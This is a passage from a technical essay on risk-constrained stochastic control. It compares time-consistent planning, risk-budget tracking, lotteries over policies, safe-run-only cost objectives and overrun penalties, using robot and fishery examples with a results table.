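If the probability of failure is limited to 1 percent, at most 2 percent of runs ever reach a point where the chance of failure is 50 percent or higher. In the two-leg version of requirement B, where the limit is 0.1, a robot damaged on the first leg faces a risk of 0.2, while an undamaged robot faces none.

Planning again after every step with the same limit, as many controllers do, makes the robot more cautious under requirement B but breaks requirement A. Under requirement B, a robot that is damaged on leg one and plans again with a limit of 0.10 goes fast on leg two with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4. Under requirement A, an undamaged robot that applies the limit of 0.55 to leg two alone is allowed to go fast, because a fast leg has a risk of 0.5. It goes fast with certainty, and the overall probability of damage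 rises to 0.75.

Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, call a sequence of planning problems time consistent if the plan that was optimal at the start remains optimal when someone solves the problem again later. Ordinary MDPs have this property, but it fails when a probability at the final step is limited and the policy depends only on the current state. Carpentier and colleagues describe keeping the same limit for every later problem as a naive modelling choice. Letting the policy depend on the whole probability distribution of the state restores consistency, though they consider the resulting equation intractable in practice.

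In small models, the controller can instead carry forward the remaining risk allowance, as in McMahan's algorithm. Requirement A allows a total risk of 0.55, and leg one uses 0.5 of it. The remaining 0.05 applies only to the half of the runs that are still undamaged, so each of those has an allowance of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. Planning leg two with that limit gives a 0.2 probability of going fast, as in the original plan.

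Under a lottery, the difference between runs is visible from the beginning. In the lottery for requirement B, 60 percent of runs follow a cautious policy with no risk of two units of damage, and the rest have a risk of 0.25. In the road-crossing example of Omidi and colleagues, a tenth of the robots never try to cross, and the others bear all of the collision risk. A tester has to repeat the draw for every run. If the tester draws only once for 29 simulated runs, there is a 60 percent chance that all of them follow the cautious policy and provide no information about the riskier policy.

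This unevenness is easy to remove. A robot that always goes fast on leg one and randomises only when it is damaged has the same reward and overall risk as the lottery, but every run starts with a risk of 0.10. At the road, the policy that gives up with probability 1/91 before each try gives every robot a risk of 0.09 while it keeps trying.

### Counting cost only on safe runs

Ending an episode at the first violation removes only part of the incentive to violate the constraint. McMahan and Zhu point out that if the episode ends when the agent exceeds its budget and the agent keeps the reward it has earned so far, it still has a reason to take unsafe actions. When the aim is to minimise cost, failing early can even give the lowest total cost.

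Schmid and colleagues (2026) change the objective so that only safe runs count. They reason that a quadcopter's battery use doesn't matter if it crashes. Setting the cost of every unsafe run to zero and changing nothing else would let the controller lower its cost by making high-cost runs unsafe. Their optimiser is therefore also allowed to leave high-cost safe runs out of both the cost and the success probability, so that making them unsafe brings no advantage.

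A single decision illustrates how the standard problem differs from the new objective. One action costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The required probability of success is 0.25. The standard problem has a unique solution, which is to choose each action with probability 0.5 and so fail on purpose in half of the runs. Under the new objective, it is equally good to choose the second action every time and count only half of the successes, which doubles the true probability of success to 0.5.

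In a larger test, a simulated delivery robot had to reach a target within 15 steps without entering an unsafe area, with probability 0.6, while using as little driving effort as possible. The table gives the average effort over 1,000 runs on four maps. The first number in each pair is for the standard policy, and the second is for the policy that counts only safe runs.

| Map | Successful runs | Failed runs | All runs |
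|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 / 16.23 | 0.96 / 6.85 | 9.84 / 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 / 14.31 | 0.68 / 6.75 | 9.46 / 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 / 12.63 | 0.72 / 6.83 | 8.47 / 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 / 7.04 | 0.73 / 4.10 | 5.85 / 5.93 |

The standard policy's failed runs use almost no effort because most of those robots stay near the start. The policy uses its permitted failures this way and otherwise takes a long, safe route. Allowing it more risk only increases the number of robots that stay behind and does not reduce the effort of the successful runs. The new policy uses the permitted risk to take shortcuts, such as the slit in the second map, and its failures are accidents on the way.

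This approach raises the average cost over all runs by up to 27 percent on these maps, and it requires the state to include a running cost total even for a plain reach-avoid constraint. The problem can also have several optimal policies with different levels of safety, as in the example with one decision, so Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation that picks the safest. Dynamic programming took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of the penalty. Neural networks trained on the same objective took at least 91 minutes and found successful routes with higher costs on three of the four maps. Learning is difficult here because the signal for success arrives only at the end of a run.

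If the objective is a non-negative reward, the option to exclude runs is unnecessary, because an unsafe run forfeits its reward anyway. Suppose the owner in requirement A pays only for runs without damage. Going fast then earns nothing once the robot is damaged. The best expected payment is 0.5. Several policies achieve it, and the safest of them go fast on exactly one leg. In longer runs, the controller has to track the reward earned so far, because damage would forfeit that reward.

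### Charging for the size of an overrun

An owner who cares about how bad a failure is can penalize each unit of damage over the budget. In the three-leg example, a penalty above 2 for each unit beyond the second makes a robot with two units go slow on leg three. The reward falls from 2.05 to 1.95, and no robot finishes with three units. The counter does not have to grow, since every unit over budget incurs the same penalty. Limiting the average loss over the worst runs (CVaR) also accounts for the size of losses, and Basak and Shapiro propose a limit based on the expected loss for the same reason.

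Someone has to choose the penalty, however, and the average overrun is harder to check by simulation than the yes-or-no question of whether a run went over budget, because it can depend on a few very large overruns. Budde and colleagues give an example in which an outcome that occurs in about one run in 1,000 dominates the average. With 500 runs, the textbook 95 percent confidence interval contained the true average only about 39 percent of the time, because most sets of 500 runs didn't include the rare outcome. A reliable upper bound on the average requires a known maximum cost per run.

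For unsafe sets, the corresponding method is to penalise every unsafe step. In one of the vehicle tests by Schmid and colleagues (2023), this penalty made the vehicle leave the restricted area as fast as possible after entering it. But the same kind of penalty led to the late collapse in the fishery, and Schmid and colleagues conclude that it does not necessarily produce meaningful behaviour either.

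### Limits that hold from every state

The owner can also require the risk to stay below $\delta$ from every state that the run reaches before a violation. Under requirement B, a damaged robot may then go fast on leg two with probability at most 0.2, and the reward falls from 1.7 to 1.6. Under requirement A, the condition changes nothing, because an undamaged robot already meets it and a damaged robot has already violated the requirement. The condition does not restrict a run after its first violation.

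In a noisy system the condition may be impossible to meet. A fish stock just above 13 units may collapse with probability above 0.25 whatever the controller does, and random variation can bring the stock there under any policy. The designer then has to make an exception for such states, for example by requiring the safest available policy there.

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, instead constrain risk measures whose assessments at different steps are consistent with one another, and solve the resulting problem by dynamic programming. The constrained quantity is generally not a plain probability of failure, so it is harder to explain to an owner or a regulator.

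Constraints that apply to every run avoid the conflict between early and late assessments. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), limits on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from the state it has reached. Limits on each run do not have this defect. McMahan and Zhu use limits of this kind, with budgets that a run must never exceed. They argue that a good overall probability does not help an agent that is already in trouble, and that a car needs actual fuel to run, not just enough fuel in expectation.

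If the probability of an overrun is zero at the start, it is also zero from every state the run can reach. McMahan and Zhu show that a deterministic policy is then always good enough, so the controller doesn't have to pick a policy at random for each run, which could make some runs riskier than others. The controller still needs the cost counter, and no policy qualifies if every action carries some chance of an overrun. For requirement B, ruling out two units of damage altogether lowers the reward from 1.7 to 1.5.
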